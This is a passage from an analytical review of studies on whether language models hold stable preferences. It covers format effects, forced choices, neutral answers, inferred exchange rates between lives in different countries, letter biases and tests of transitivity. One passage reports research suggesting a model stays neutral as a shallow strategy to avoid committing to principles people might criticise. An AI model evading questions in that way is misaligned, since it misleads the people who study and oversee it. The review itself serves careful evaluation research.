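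The researchers asked each question 15 times to separate persistent differences from noise. Answers to the two kinds of question differed by more than chance would explain in 41.7% to 87.5% of 48 comparisons, depending on the model. The preferred offer clearly changed in only 2.1% to 12.5%, so most of the differences were in how much better an offer was. For Claude Opus 4.8, for example, the answers differed in 41 of the 48 comparisons, but the preference reversed in only six.

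Qwen 3.6 27B had the lowest rate of disagreement, 41.7%, but it isn't necessarily the most consistent model. It also had the largest errors on hotels, where even the best-fitting utility function missed its average answers by about 45% of the typical price. Noisier answers make it harder to show that a disagreement isn't due to chance, which may explain why so few of its disagreements were significant.

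Researchers can also infer dollar values from choices alone. If a model often picks a more expensive room with a better review score, they can estimate how much extra it will pay for each point. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) did this with 28 models choosing between New York hotels. At a price of about $250 a night, one extra point on a ten-point review scale was worth $107 to GPT-5.4, $222 to its Mini version and $500 to the smallest version, Nano. When Kireyev retested some models with reformatted prompts and longer lists of hotels, the dollar values shifted systematically, but the order of the models stayed the same.

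Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, found that a description can greatly change the inferred value. Llama 3.3 70B chose as if access to a hotel's club were worth 1,874 Hong Kong dollars. When the researchers removed the mention of breakfast and evening cocktails from the description, the value fell to 864.

The researchers suggest that long descriptions can inflate an attribute's importance and that hotels could exploit this. That may be true, but the short version also leaves out useful information. A guest who learns that club access includes breakfast has a good reason to pay more for it. To test the effect of length alone, the researchers would have to add words without mentioning more benefits.

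### How high correlations hide reversals

In these studies, broad orderings tend to stay the same when the format changes, while exact values and close comparisons often change. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that four large models ranked films similarly when the preference question was reworded, with average correlations between 0.84 and 0.88. Repeating the ranking with the same wording gave correlations of 0.83 to 0.93 across eight models, so rewording seems to have changed the rankings only slightly more than repetition did. Asking instead for recommendations for a general audience gave rankings that correlated with the originals at only about 0.26 to 0.31. The two rankings can differ without being inconsistent, because someone's favourite film may be a poor recommendation for most people.

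A high correlation can hide many reversals between close options, as it can in Mazeika and colleagues' robustness checks. An example with invented numbers shows how many. Suppose a model's underlying utilities for a large set of outcomes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and each format shifts each outcome's utility by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2.

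The variance of the utilities in each format is 1² + 0.2² = 1.04, of which 1 is common to both formats. The utilities from the two formats therefore correlate at 1/1.04, or 0.96.

If two outcomes lie 0.1 apart and each has its own shift, the measured gap between them has a standard deviation of √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.283. A format then puts them in the right order with probability Φ(0.1/0.283), or 64%. Two formats disagree when one is right and the other is wrong, which happens in 2 × 0.64 × 0.36, or about 46%, of such pairs. Unrelated formats would disagree on 50%.

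| Gap between the underlying utilities | Pairs on which the two formats disagree |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% |
| 0.2 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 7% |
| 1 | Less than 0.1% |

The formats disagree on only about 9% of all pairs, because most outcomes are far apart. Only about 6% of pairs have outcomes within 0.1 of each other, but those may be the ones a researcher cares about, such as saving a life in one country versus saving a life in another.

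The model in this example has a single set of stable values, so frequent reversals between close options don't refute the stable-value reading. But they mean a high correlation can't support a claim about any particular close pair. Repeating the questions in the same format wouldn't help, but using more formats would if their shifts were independent. Averaging over 25 formats would reduce the typical shift from 0.2 to 0.04.

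### Whether the variation is random

Despite its title, Khan and colleagues' *Randomness, Not Representation* mostly measures shifts that aren't random in the usual sense. In the terms used for the river ratings, they are format effects rather than noise. At temperature 0, if reversing the scale changes a model's answer once, it will almost certainly do so again. The paper's significance tests also support this reading, since they check whether a shift is larger than chance would produce.

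Some prompt changes shift different models in the same direction. Nguyen and Ahmad found that making a prompt either friendlier or more combative tended to move models towards the secular and self-expressive corner of the map. Mistral 7B moved the most, by 2.4 map units, which is comparable to the distance between some countries, while Qwen2.5 3B moved by at most 0.11. If most wordings shift answers in the same direction, averaging over them won't remove the shift.

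"Randomness" fits better if it means that the shifts are unrelated to the question's subject. Many of them are also hard to predict. Schwager and colleagues found that Qwen models were especially sensitive to the instructions and Llama models to the option symbols, with no pattern that held across all the models. Such a shift is repeatable once found, but one model's reaction is of little help in predicting another's.

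The distinction matters in practice because researchers treat noise and format effects differently. If they think answers vary at random, they will ask more often and report a narrower margin of error. Messing shows with simulations that when the margin ignores the choice of prompt and judge, adding test items can narrow it around an estimate that may be wrong, so it contains the right answer less and less often. In his applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than they should have been.

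Arbitrary format effects are compatible with stable values, since each format could distort the same underlying ranking. But they make it harder to support the claim that a model has stable values, because anyone who attributes an answer to those values has to show that another equally reasonable prompt wouldn't have changed it.

### Shared structure in questionnaire answers

Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* that models' scores on different questionnaires are strongly related. If the models' answers had nothing stable behind them, these scores should be unrelated. The researchers gave 50 models 45 psychological questionnaires on subjects such as personality, empathy and well-being, with each item in a separate prompt. A single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the differences between the models' scores. If the 45 scores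 were unrelated, the largest dimension would account for only about 8%.

The shared pattern in the answers is good evidence that they aren't mere noise. It appeared even though the researchers sampled at temperature 1, and independent noise would tend to weaken such a pattern. Since the models couldn't see their earlier answers, the pattern must come from the models or from something common to the prompts.

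But the dimension doesn't correspond to any trait the questionnaires were designed to measure. It seems partly to reflect how readily a model attributes feelings and bodily sensations to itself. Three raters judged how much each statement implied an inner life and how socially desirable it was to agree with it. Models that scored high on the dimension agreed more with statements that implied an inner life and less with socially desirable ones. These two ratings and four others together explained only 22.1% of the variation in how closely statements tracked the dimension.

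A model could therefore get a high score for empathy because it tends to endorse any statement about feelings, which isn't the same as valuing other people's welfare. That tendency may still be stable, and Plisiecki and colleagues suggest that developers may have created it by training models to be agreeable but not to pass themselves off as human.

The tendency may also depend on the prompt. When the researchers told the models to answer as a typical human, they disagreed less on many statements, and a score based on those statements correlated at 0.86 with the main dimension. So the models differ partly in whom they describe when the prompt leaves this open. Every prompt asked for a single number on a printed scale, so the study doesn't show whether the dimension would persist under a larger change of format. The findings fit together if models have stable habits of responding that a change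 of format can alter or redirect.

### What a fair comparison with people would need

People show format effects too, which may be a reason not to hold them against language models. In a famous example, asking about American reporters first raised Americans' willingness to admit communist reporters by 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, about three times the 0.114 that Khan and colleagues used as their benchmark. But the first question gave people a reason to change their answer, namely fairness, and reversing the order of the options doesn't. The example is also famous because the effect was so large, so it may not be typical.

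The benchmark of 0.114 can't show whether models are less stable than people, because it measures how countries differ, not how people react to a change of format. Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that they had no human control group. To make the comparison, researchers would have to give people and models the same questions in the same formats.

Researchers would also need to choose formats that are clearly equivalent. O'Donoghue and colleagues describe experiments that nearly meet this standard. Some people make a single choice between two lotteries, while others make the same choice as one row in a longer list. Because the options are identical, anyone with a settled preference should choose the same way in both formats. Researchers could give models both versions in separate prompts.

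This comparison needs individual people's answers as well as group averages. Suppose reversing a scale moves one person in ten up a step and another one in ten down. The group's average doesn't change, although a fifth of the people gave a different answer. Comparing that average with one model's changes on individual questions would make people look much steadier than they are. Each person should answer in both formats, and some should answer twice in the same format, so that researchers can tell a format effect from forgetfulness or a change of mind. The models would need the same repetitions, at a temperature above 0.

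Ford and colleagues propose running their test on people and models with the same items. They think the useful question for a designer is whether a model departs from a single utility function more than the people it stands in for. The experiment would also show whether people and models fail on the same comparisons. If they do, the models may have learned human habits from their training text. If changing the labels from "1–5" to "A–E" disrupts a model's answers but hardly affects people's, the model's inconsistency has a different source.

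Finding that people are just as inconsistent would not show that models have stable values. Slovic and others take format effects in people as evidence that people construct many of their preferences when asked, and the same argument would apply to models. The comparison supports the view that models have stable values only if independent evidence shows that people's values are stable despite format effects and that models resemble people in this respect.

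## Forced choices, neutral options and position effects

Researchers can change a question's wording, labels and scale and still require the respondent to favour one option. Mazeika and colleagues used an A-or-B question that was a forced choice, meaning the respondent must pick an option and has no neutral answer available. The answer is hardest to interpret when the respondent favours neither option, because that could happen for several reasons.

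### Four reasons for favouring neither option

Suppose an official has to say which of two charities should get a grant. She may be indifferent because she judges them equally good. She may find them incomparable because one funds opera and the other malaria nets, and her values don't settle how to weigh music against health. She may refuse to answer because she thinks officials should stay neutral, even if she privately prefers one. Or she may have no attitude to either charity because she has never heard of them and doesn't care what they do.

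If the form only has boxes for "A" and "B", she will tick one, and a reader can't tell which case it was. Further questions could help. Suppose a donor offers to add $100 to the grant if it goes to the opera charity.

| Her state | Opera charity with the extra $100, or malaria charity? | Opera charity with or without the extra $100? |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Opera charity | With |
| Finds them incomparable | Still can't rank them | With |
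| Refuses to compare charities | Still refuses | With |
| Has no attitude to either | Still favours neither | Doesn't care |

A language model that has to print "A" or "B" could pick one at random, print the same letter every time, or follow some slight association with one of the outcomes.

Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's ranking may have gaps, but their format can't record them because it treats every tested pair as either a preference or a tie. They treat a model's preferences as more complete when it becomes "less indifferent", which they measure by how far its choice rates are from 50%. By their own definition, however, someone who is indifferent between all outcomes has complete preferences. A model could also choose decisively when forced to and still have many gaps in its ranking.

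In the NeurIPS 2025 version of the paper, Mazeika and colleagues apply the same measure to an imaginary model that picks "A" or "B" at random. Its average confidence was 58.7%, because 20 coin flips seldom split evenly. A model that always picked "A" would score exactly 50%, although it would be no more indifferent than the random one. GPT-4o scored 90.3%, and its fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of held-out choices, compared with 50.3% for the random model. So most of GPT-4o's forced choices clearly aren't random.

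### From choices to exchange rates

The most disturbing result in the original paper was that GPT-4o seemed to value lives in some countries far above lives in others. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to outcomes of the form "N units of X", such as a number of lives in a particular country. They then drew a curve through the utilities for each country,

U(N) = a ln(N) + b,

where b is the utility of saving one life and a is how much the number of lives matters. On a logarithmic curve, every doubling adds the same utility, so going from one life to two adds as much as going from 50 to 100. The curves fitted closely, and the researchers dropped any that didn't.

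An exchange rate is the ratio of lives at which two curves give equal utility. If Japan and the United States have the same a, then M American lives are worth as much as N Japanese lives when

M / N = e^((b for Japan − b for the US) / a).

(If a differs between the countries, the ratio changes with the number of lives. The researchers combined comparisons in both directions to get a single rate.)

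They report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life. The blogger Arctotherium writes in *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated* that the results put the value of Nigerian lives at about 20 times that of American lives, with lives in Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany and Britain in between, in descending order.

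These ratios depend heavily on a. Suppose saving one Japanese person has a utility 0.46 higher than saving one American. If a is 1, the exchange rate is e^0.46, or about 1.6. If a is 0.2, it is e^2.3, or about 10. The preference for the Japanese person is the same in both cases, but the number of people saved has less effect on the second model's choices. If the number had no effect, a would be 0, and any preference between countries would give an infinite exchange rate. A rate of ten to one can therefore mean a strong preference between countries, or a weak one in a model whose choices depend little on the number of people saved.

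### The same countries with a neutral option

Khan and colleagues suspected that the unequal values came from the missing neutral option. They compared single lives from every pair of the same 11 countries, in both orders. One scale had four answers, from "Strongly prefer Option A" to "Strongly prefer Option B", and the other added "No preference" in the middle. They converted the answers to numbers from 0 to 1 and averaged them for each country.

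On the four-point scale, some countries scored higher than others. On the five-point scale, GPT-4o chose "No preference" all 330 times (55 pairs from eleven countries, each presented in two orders and three runs), so every country scored exactly 0.50.

The two studies measured different quantities. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings of one life against one life, while Mazeika and colleagues derived ratios from curves over many numbers of lives. The ratings on the four-point scale therefore reproduced the general finding that GPT-4o ranks lives unequally, but they can't confirm or refute a rate of ten to one. The neutral answers conflict with that rate if we take both at face value, because a model that would give up ten Americans for one Japanese person should not be neutral between one of each.

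Khan and colleagues regard the hierarchy as an artefact of the format, but two simple artefacts can be ruled out. If GPT-4o had always answered "Somewhat prefer Option A", each country would have gained as much when listed first as it lost when listed second, and all would have scored 0.50. If it had picked at random between the two "somewhat" answers, chance would typically have moved a country's average by only about 0.02, since each average covers 60 ratings. Any larger differences must have had something to do with the countries.

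The choices might still have had little to do with valuing lives. A woman who had to save one of two strangers, and knew only their nationalities, might pick the one whose country she had read about that morning. If she used the same rule every time, her choices would form a consistent ranking, but she might be horrified to hear it described as her view of what their lives were worth.

Mazeika and colleagues favour a different explanation. They say GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people when asked outright, but that its choices taken together imply a ranking. A midpoint option can hide a weak preference. Answers on the five-point scale are 0.25 apart, so a respondent who rounds to the nearest answer will report "No preference" for any leaning smaller than 0.125.

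However, GPT-4o answered at temperature 1, so a leaning near that cut-off would occasionally have produced "Somewhat prefer". None of the 330 answers was "Somewhat prefer", so its underlying rate is probably below 1%. If this explanation is right, the leaning must be slight, and the large exchange rates would have to come mostly from GPT-4o's weak response to numbers. Calling those rates "deeply ingrained biases", as Mazeika and colleagues do, would then be misleading.

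The neutral answer could also be something GPT-4o learned to say in training, whatever its other tendencies. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, found a similar pattern in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They asked three models general questions, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then gave them concrete cases. Claude stayed neutral on the general questions about 84% of the time, even though the prompts demanded one of two answers, but it did choose in the concrete cases. Gu and colleagues suspect "a shallow alignment strategy" that lets the model avoid committing to principles that people might criticise.

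An answer can be learned without being shallow. Many people learn from others that all lives count equally, and mean it. Claude's silence on general questions may also have been reasonable, since the right answer to many of them depends on the case. GPT-4o's neutral answer would be shallow if it didn't guide the model's other choices, and the results on the four-point scale are some evidence that it doesn't. The findings also fit the idea of competing orders, if GPT-4o falls back on its associations with countries only when the format prevents it from saying that all lives count equally.

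Changing the numbers would be a better test than changing the scale again. If GPT-4o is indifferent between one Japanese and one American life, and gives any weight to how many people it saves, it should prefer saving two Americans to saving one Japanese person. If it still answers "No preference" when the choice is between one Japanese person and ten Americans, the answer resembles the official's refusal more than a judgement that the lives are equal. The test would also distinguish a slight preference for Japanese lives from a real rate of ten to one, because one or two extra American lives would reverse only the slight preference.

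Researchers should also make the choice clearer. Both studies describe the options as "observations about the state of the world", and neither template states that the people in the other option will die. A model might treat the options as two news items and pick the one that is more surprising or welcome. Its answer would then show a kind of preference, but it wouldn't show an exchange rate between lives.

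### Models that always pick "A"

Models sometimes pick the same letter whichever outcome it stands for. When asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o picked "A" whichever option came first. At $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it chose the car in both. On pairs where the models had no firm preference, GPT-4o tended towards "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards "B".

Mazeika and colleagues call this a learned strategy for expressing indifference. As evidence, they report that averaging the two orders, which turns a consistent "A" into a 50–50 tie, makes the fitted utilities much better at predicting held-out choices in a wide range of models. If these answers had contained information about the outcomes, treating them as ties should have made the predictions worse.

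This is a good reason to count such pairs as ties when fitting utilities. It doesn't show that the model uses the letter to express anything, because a constant bias towards "A" would have the same effect. Suppose, for example, that the log-odds of picking "A" are the utility of option A minus the utility of option B, plus 2, whatever the options are.

| How much better x is than y | Picks "A" when x is A | Picks "A" when x is B | Average rate for x |
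|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 88% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 91% | 85% | 53% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 5% | 98% |

In this imaginary model, the bias determines close calls without any strategy, and a large difference in utility outweighs it, much as in GPT-4o's choices between the money and the car. Averaging would cancel the bias and so improve the fit here too. A constant bias also explains why each model prefers the same letter across close pairs.

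In the second row, the model slightly prefers x and would pick it 57% of the time without the bias, but the averaged rate is only 53%. With ten samples in each order, a researcher couldn't distinguish that from a tie. So a model may look indifferent between two options when it has a small preference that the letter bias hides.

Even without a letter bias, a tie may not mean that the model is indifferent. Suppose GPT-4o picked "A" in both orders at $2,500, $3,000 and $3,500. If it prefers more money to less, it can't be indifferent between the car and each of those sums. Such a range of ties would suggest that the model can't rank the car against those sums, or that its letter bias is stronger than its preference. The published example has only three amounts, far apart, so it doesn't show whether such a range exists.

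The comparison of countries is a more serious problem for the idea of a learned strategy. If GPT-4o expressed indifference by repeating a letter, and it was indifferent between nationalities, its forced choices should have ranked all the countries equally. They produced a hierarchy instead, so by that test GPT-4o isn't indifferent. But when "No preference" was an option, GPT-4o chose it every time. At least one of these supposed signs of indifference must be measuring something else. Researchers could learn more by adding a neutral option both to the pairs on which a model repeats a letter and to the other pairs. If the model chooses it only when the pair is one of those with a repeated letter, the repetition probably does go with indifference.

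### "Equal" and "depends" as separate answers

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, two at a time. The models could favour either value, answer that the two should count equally, or answer that it depends or they can't decide. Having two neutral options separates indifference from some other reasons for favouring neither value, though the second option still combines "it depends" with "I cannot decide", which are different answers.

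Between 48.2% and 100% of the replies were neutral, depending on the model. Qwen3 8B's replies were mostly "it depends". Mahajan and colleagues infer that forced choices often make models appear to have decisive preferences when they may have none.

However, the rates may partly come from the new format. The neutral answers were options C and D in all five versions of the question, so a habit of picking later options would have raised the rates. Offering a neutral answer also encourages respondents to choose it, as Zaller and Feldman's survey showed with people who knew little about politics. And someone whose values are settled but depend on context would probably answer "it depends" if told only that privacy and truthfulness conflict.

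The researchers then compared these stated preferences with what they call revealed preferences, a model's choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas. The dilemmas are imaginary, so the choices show what the model says it would do. Each action in a dilemma serves certain values, and choosing it counts as a win for those values. These wins produce a second ranking of the 16 values, and the researchers measured how well it matched the first.

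| Neutral answers allowed for stated values | Neutral answers allowed in dilemmas | Match between the two rankings | Correlation of the match with model capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Varies widely between models | −0.20 |
| Yes | No | Much closer | 0.58 |
| Yes | Yes | Near zero or negative for many models | −0.04 |

For Llama 3.1 405B, allowing neutral answers only for stated values raised the correlation between the rankings from about 0.2 to about 0.7. A researcher could therefore report either a large or a fairly small gap between the same model's stated values and its choices, depending on the answer format.

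The improvement came when Mahajan and colleagues dropped every neutral reply and ranked the values by the rest, which presumably reflected the model's firmer views. This supports the idea that models have some priorities that hold across the two formats, but it doesn't show that they have a ranking of all 16 values. Each model gave 1,200 replies, covering 240 ordered pairs in five wordings. If 95% of them were neutral, the ranking would rest on 60 replies, or seven or eight comparisons for each value.

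The poor match when both formats allowed neutral answers is also hard to interpret. Mistral's 8-billion-parameter models stayed neutral in nearly all the dilemmas, so there was little left to rank. A model that answered "it depends" to almost everything in both formats would be very consistent, yet the correlation between its few remaining choices could take any value. Mahajan and colleagues accept that the correlation is unreliable in this case. They argue that researchers should include neutral answers in the model of preferences instead of discarding them.

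More capable models had closer matches only in the middle condition. That result comes from 16 models, and it lost statistical significance when the researchers used the ordinary correlation coefficient instead of a rank-based one. It is at most weak evidence that larger models better follow their own stated priorities.

Some of the gap between stated and revealed preferences comes from comparing questions that aren't equivalent. Gu and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 approved of sacrificing one life to save five, but wouldn't steer a car into two people to save five. They count this as a deviation from its stated principle, but it hadn't approved of sacrificing two, and many people would draw a line somewhere between one and five.

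Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap. They put each model's own ranking of the 16 values at the start of the prompt and told it to always follow the higher-ranked value in a conflict. This helped a few small models but worsened the match for many others, including all the Claude models. If the stated ranking already guided a model's choices, repeating it should have done no harm. The instructions may have been too much to apply, since they listed 16 definitions and a decision procedure. Mahajan and colleagues cite an earlier study by Liu and colleagues in which similar instructions improved the match by about 23% with three values but only 4% with six. The models may also have disagreed with the researchers about which values an action served, so they could have followed the ranking and still seemed to depart from it.

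## Whether one noisy ranking explains a model's choices

If one ranking explains a model's choices, making an outcome better should never make the model less likely to choose it. Ajayi and colleagues tested this prediction on ten models, six of them both with and without reasoning.

### Improving an outcome step by step

The researchers started with the outcomes Mazeika and colleagues had written and kept those with a quality that could get gradually better or worse, such as the depth of a recession. They excluded outcomes that vary only in amount, such as receiving $10, and those with no clear direction, such as growth in the number of Hindus. Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote three worse and three better versions of each outcome. With the original in the middle, these form a seven-step "value ladder".

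Some of the 146 ladders were faulty, so the researchers used GPT-5.5 to audit them. They kept a ladder if GPT-5.5 preferred the higher step in at least 95% of direct comparisons, ranked all seven steps in the intended order, and didn't find strong signs that the steps changed something besides the intended quality. One hundred ladders met all three conditions. The last condition was lenient because it excluded only the 22 ladders that clearly failed it. Nine clearly passed, and the other 115 stayed in unless they failed another condition. Some of the ladders they kept may therefore change two things at once, which could give a model with stable values a reason to prefer a lower step.

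Each model then compared every step with 30 fixed statements from other subject areas, 20 times per pair. For each ladder and statement, this gives a curve of seven rates, showing how often the model chose each step. The strict monotonicity score is the share of a model's 3,000 curves that never fall. A curve of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% passes, but it would fail if the fifth rate were 48%.

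| Model | Curves that never fall: no reasoning | With reasoning | Curves with a clear upward trend: no reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
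| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Even with reasoning, scores in the GPT-5.4 family don't rise steadily with size, and Mini, the middle model, still did best. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 60.0%, slightly more than the largest GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suspect that distillation (training a small model on a larger one's outputs) may make the small model more coherent. That would make it hard to separate the effects of size and training.

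Despite the low scores, the models clearly respond to improvements along the ladders, though often not in perfect order. Across all the models, 77% of curves had a clear upward trend. The researchers also predicted choices for a fifth of the pairs from the other four fifths. Given one trial in which a model chose the ladder's outcome and one in which it didn't, they predicted a higher chance of that choice for the first trial 92% of the time. When they shuffled the order of the steps, this fell to 66%.

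A high score can also be misleading, because a flat curve counts as one that never falls. A model that always answered "A" would choose every step half the time once both orders were combined, and it would score 100%. With reasoning, 80.1% of Claude Opus 4.6's curves never fell but only 58.0% had a clear upward trend, so at least 22% passed without one. Flat curves aren't evidence that a model ranks the steps, though they can be sensible, since no change in the minimum wage makes up for a nuclear war.

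### The score of a stable but noisy chooser

Ajayi and colleagues expect a coherent model to score close to 100%. A model with a stable ranking but noisy choices would score much lower. Suppose its true rate of choosing each step rises evenly from 20% at the bottom of the ladder to 80% at the top, and it makes 20 independent choices per step. By chance, it will often choose a higher step fewer times than the one below it, so only about 19% of curves will never fall. If the true rates rise from 5% to 95%, about 53% will never fall. Without reasoning, Nano and Mini score in the same range.

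But this kind of noise probably didn't lower the models' scores. The researchers set the temperature to 0, so a model's 20 choices are closer to two independent samples, one for each order of the options.

Any errors would then be mostly fixed, meaning that each pair of statements has its own error, which repetition doesn't remove. Suppose the seven steps are equally spaced in value and the other statement falls midway between the fourth and fifth. If the fixed errors are typically as large as one step, about 80% of curves will never fall. With errors of two steps, the share drops to 46%, and with errors of three steps, to 29%. Fixed errors around a stable ranking could therefore produce scores like those in the table, but for most of the models the errors would have to be large compared with the steps.

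The models made far fewer errors when they compared two steps of the same ladder directly. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 preferred the higher step 99.0% of the time, although only 41.3% of its curves never fell. Doubts about how bad a recession would be don't explain this difference. They cancel out when a model compares two recessions, which could make similar options easier to compare, as with Savage's two bicycles. But they raise or lower all the steps together, so they wouldn't make a higher step less popular than a lower one.

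This allows a more decisive test. In any random utility model, if step 5 is better than step 4 in 99% of draws, then in those draws it also beats anything step 4 beats. So the model's true choice rate can fall by at most one percentage point from step 4 to step 5. A larger fall would count against every random utility model, including those with unequal noise or a mix of rankings.

This test requires knowing how far the curves fall, which Ajayi and colleagues don't report. It also requires a temperature of 1, because at temperature 0 a fall in the underlying probability from 51% to 49% can switch a model from always choosing an option to never choosing it.

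The researchers also argue that if the incoherence were only noise, it would be spread evenly across subjects. Without reasoning, the models averaged 68% on ladders about life and species, but 40% on religion and 38% on personal freedom. However, noise reverses more choices when options are close in value, and subjects may differ in how close their options are. The averages also come from just four ladders on life and species, three on personal freedom and one on religion, so a single odd ladder could explain the low score for religion.

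### What reasoning changes

A model that reasons writes out its thinking before it answers. Reasoning raised the scores of the GPT-5.4 models by 17 to 33 points, and with reasoning, Nano did about as well as the largest of them. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score by four points and Nemotron's by two, but lowered GLM-4.5's by nine. The effect may depend on how each company trains its models to reason. Longer reasoning alone doesn't explain the difference, because the GPT-5.4 models could write at most 150 to 200 tokens (words or word fragments), while the others could write 3,000.

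Clear upward trends also became less common with reasoning in all six models in the table, so some of the improvement may come from curves that became flat. For example, a model that reasons may conclude that one subject matters more than the other, whichever step it sees.

Ajayi and colleagues think reasoning brings out values a model already has rather than creating new ones. They point out that models gained most on subjects where they were already fairly coherent. GPT-5.4 rose from 56% to 90% on life and species, but only from 7% to 10% on religion. They argue that if reasoning created coherence, the gains should be largest where coherence was lowest. But that did happen across the GPT-5.4 models, where Nano started with the lowest score and gained the most.

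Reasoning could also make a model's answers consistent without revealing an existing value, because the model can work out from scratch, every time it is asked, that fewer deaths are better.

### Several rankings in one model

A model might also be inconsistent because it has several rankings and switches between them. Chawla and colleagues tested this with seven open models and four tasks of 50 items each. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice, which of two US cities had more residents, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in both orders and under four wordings, with random letters as labels.

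They first tested strong stochastic transitivity. They ordered every three items A, B and C by overall win rate, then measured how far the rate for A over C fell below the larger of the rates for A over B and B over C. They compared the average shortfall with that in simulated choices, where the choice rate depended only on the gap between two items' overall win rates. The models' shortfall was larger in nearly all cases, even within a single wording and order. The excess was about one percentage point for Gemma 4 31B on city populations and nine for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas.

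The researchers then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings. For each choice, their model draws one ranking at random, with some rankings more likely than others. The choice then follows the Bradley-Terry formula with random lapses, using that ranking's utilities and lapse rate.

They counted the rankings with a measure that gives less weight to rare ones. If the rankings have probabilities π₁, π₂ and so on, the effective number of rankings is e^(−Σ πk ln πk). Two equally common rankings give 2, while a 90–10 split gives about 1.4.

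| Whose choices | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
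| People | 2.57 | – | – | – |

(An asterisk marks a fit that the researchers flagged as unreliable.)

The human figure of 2.57 comes from three rankings. The most common, with a weight of 59%, tends to spare children and pregnant women, and Gemma 4 31B's single ranking resembles it. The second, with 26%, tends to spare doctors and executives. But the human data pool many people's answers, so the figure could reflect disagreement between people who each have one ranking. It doesn't show that one person is as divided as some of the models seem to be.

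When the researchers left out a fifth of the pairs at a time, the mixture usually predicted choices on the omitted pairs at least as well as a single ranking did. Its advantage was largest on moral dilemmas and half-lives.

Half-lives have nothing to do with values, so needing several rankings isn't a sign of having several value systems. Chawla and colleagues interpret the factual results as confusion about particular items. For example, Denver is the 19th largest US city, but DeepSeek-R1 14B's main ranking puts it 41st out of 50 and two others put it third. Chawla and colleagues interpret the moral results as competing values, but DeepSeek-R1 14B needs about four rankings for half-lives and almost five for moral dilemmas, and it could be confused about both. Five was the most the method allowed, and in simulations the method was less reliable with that many. A figure close to five may mean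 that no small set of rankings fits the choices.

### Unequal noise or true cycles

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking, however noisy, can explain the choices, because they claim that every random utility model satisfies strong transitivity. That is true if every option is equally noisy, but the woman who had never been on a trek had a single fixed ranking and still violated strong transitivity. The Thurstone model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted gives each outcome its own variance, so it can violate strong transitivity too, and this test doesn't refute it.

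Some of the new results support this objection. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the mixture needed only one ranking, yet the choices still violated the strong condition. For OLMo 3 7B's choices between isotopes, the excess shortfall was about eight percentage points. Something other than a mixture, such as unequal noise or errors tied to particular pairs, must have caused these violations.

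True cycles would be much harder to reconcile with one ranking. Chawla and colleagues describe one in GPT-OSS 20B. The model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. With symmetric noise, a single ranking can't produce this pattern in the long run, whatever the variances.

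It isn't clear how common these cycles are. The researchers present this group of three as an example, and fifty items form 19,600 such groups. They say they also tested weak transitivity, which cycles violate, but they report figures for only two other tests. The first shows violations of the strong condition. The second checks whether odds multiply along a chain, which the Bradley-Terry model requires but most other models with a single ranking don't, so failing it is weak evidence against a ranking.

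A mixture of rankings can also produce a cycle, as it did for the advisor whose preferred meeting place depended on where she was teaching. But under the triangle inequality, the three choice rates in such a cycle can't add up to more than 200%. A mixture could produce rates of 60%, 60% and 75%, but not three rates of 80%. Researchers could check this with the choices Chawla and colleagues have already collected. Cycles clearly above the limit would rule out a mixture as well as a single ranking.

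The held-out predictions leave a similar gap, because the single-ranking models in that comparison all give every item the same amount of noise. A Thurstone model with a separate variance for each item would be a fairer comparison, and it needs only two numbers per item, while a mixture of five rankings needs five. If it predicted equally well, several rankings would be unnecessary.

The researchers acknowledge that correlated noise can also look like several rankings. Suppose a model's willingness to sacrifice executives rises and falls from one answer to the next, for all executives together. One could describe this as switching between two rankings or as one ranking with correlated noise, and collecting more choices of the same kind might never show which description is better. It would help to know whether the same rankings reappear in other tasks, or whether the reasons a model writes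 down match the ranking it seems to be using.

### Rankings that change with the task

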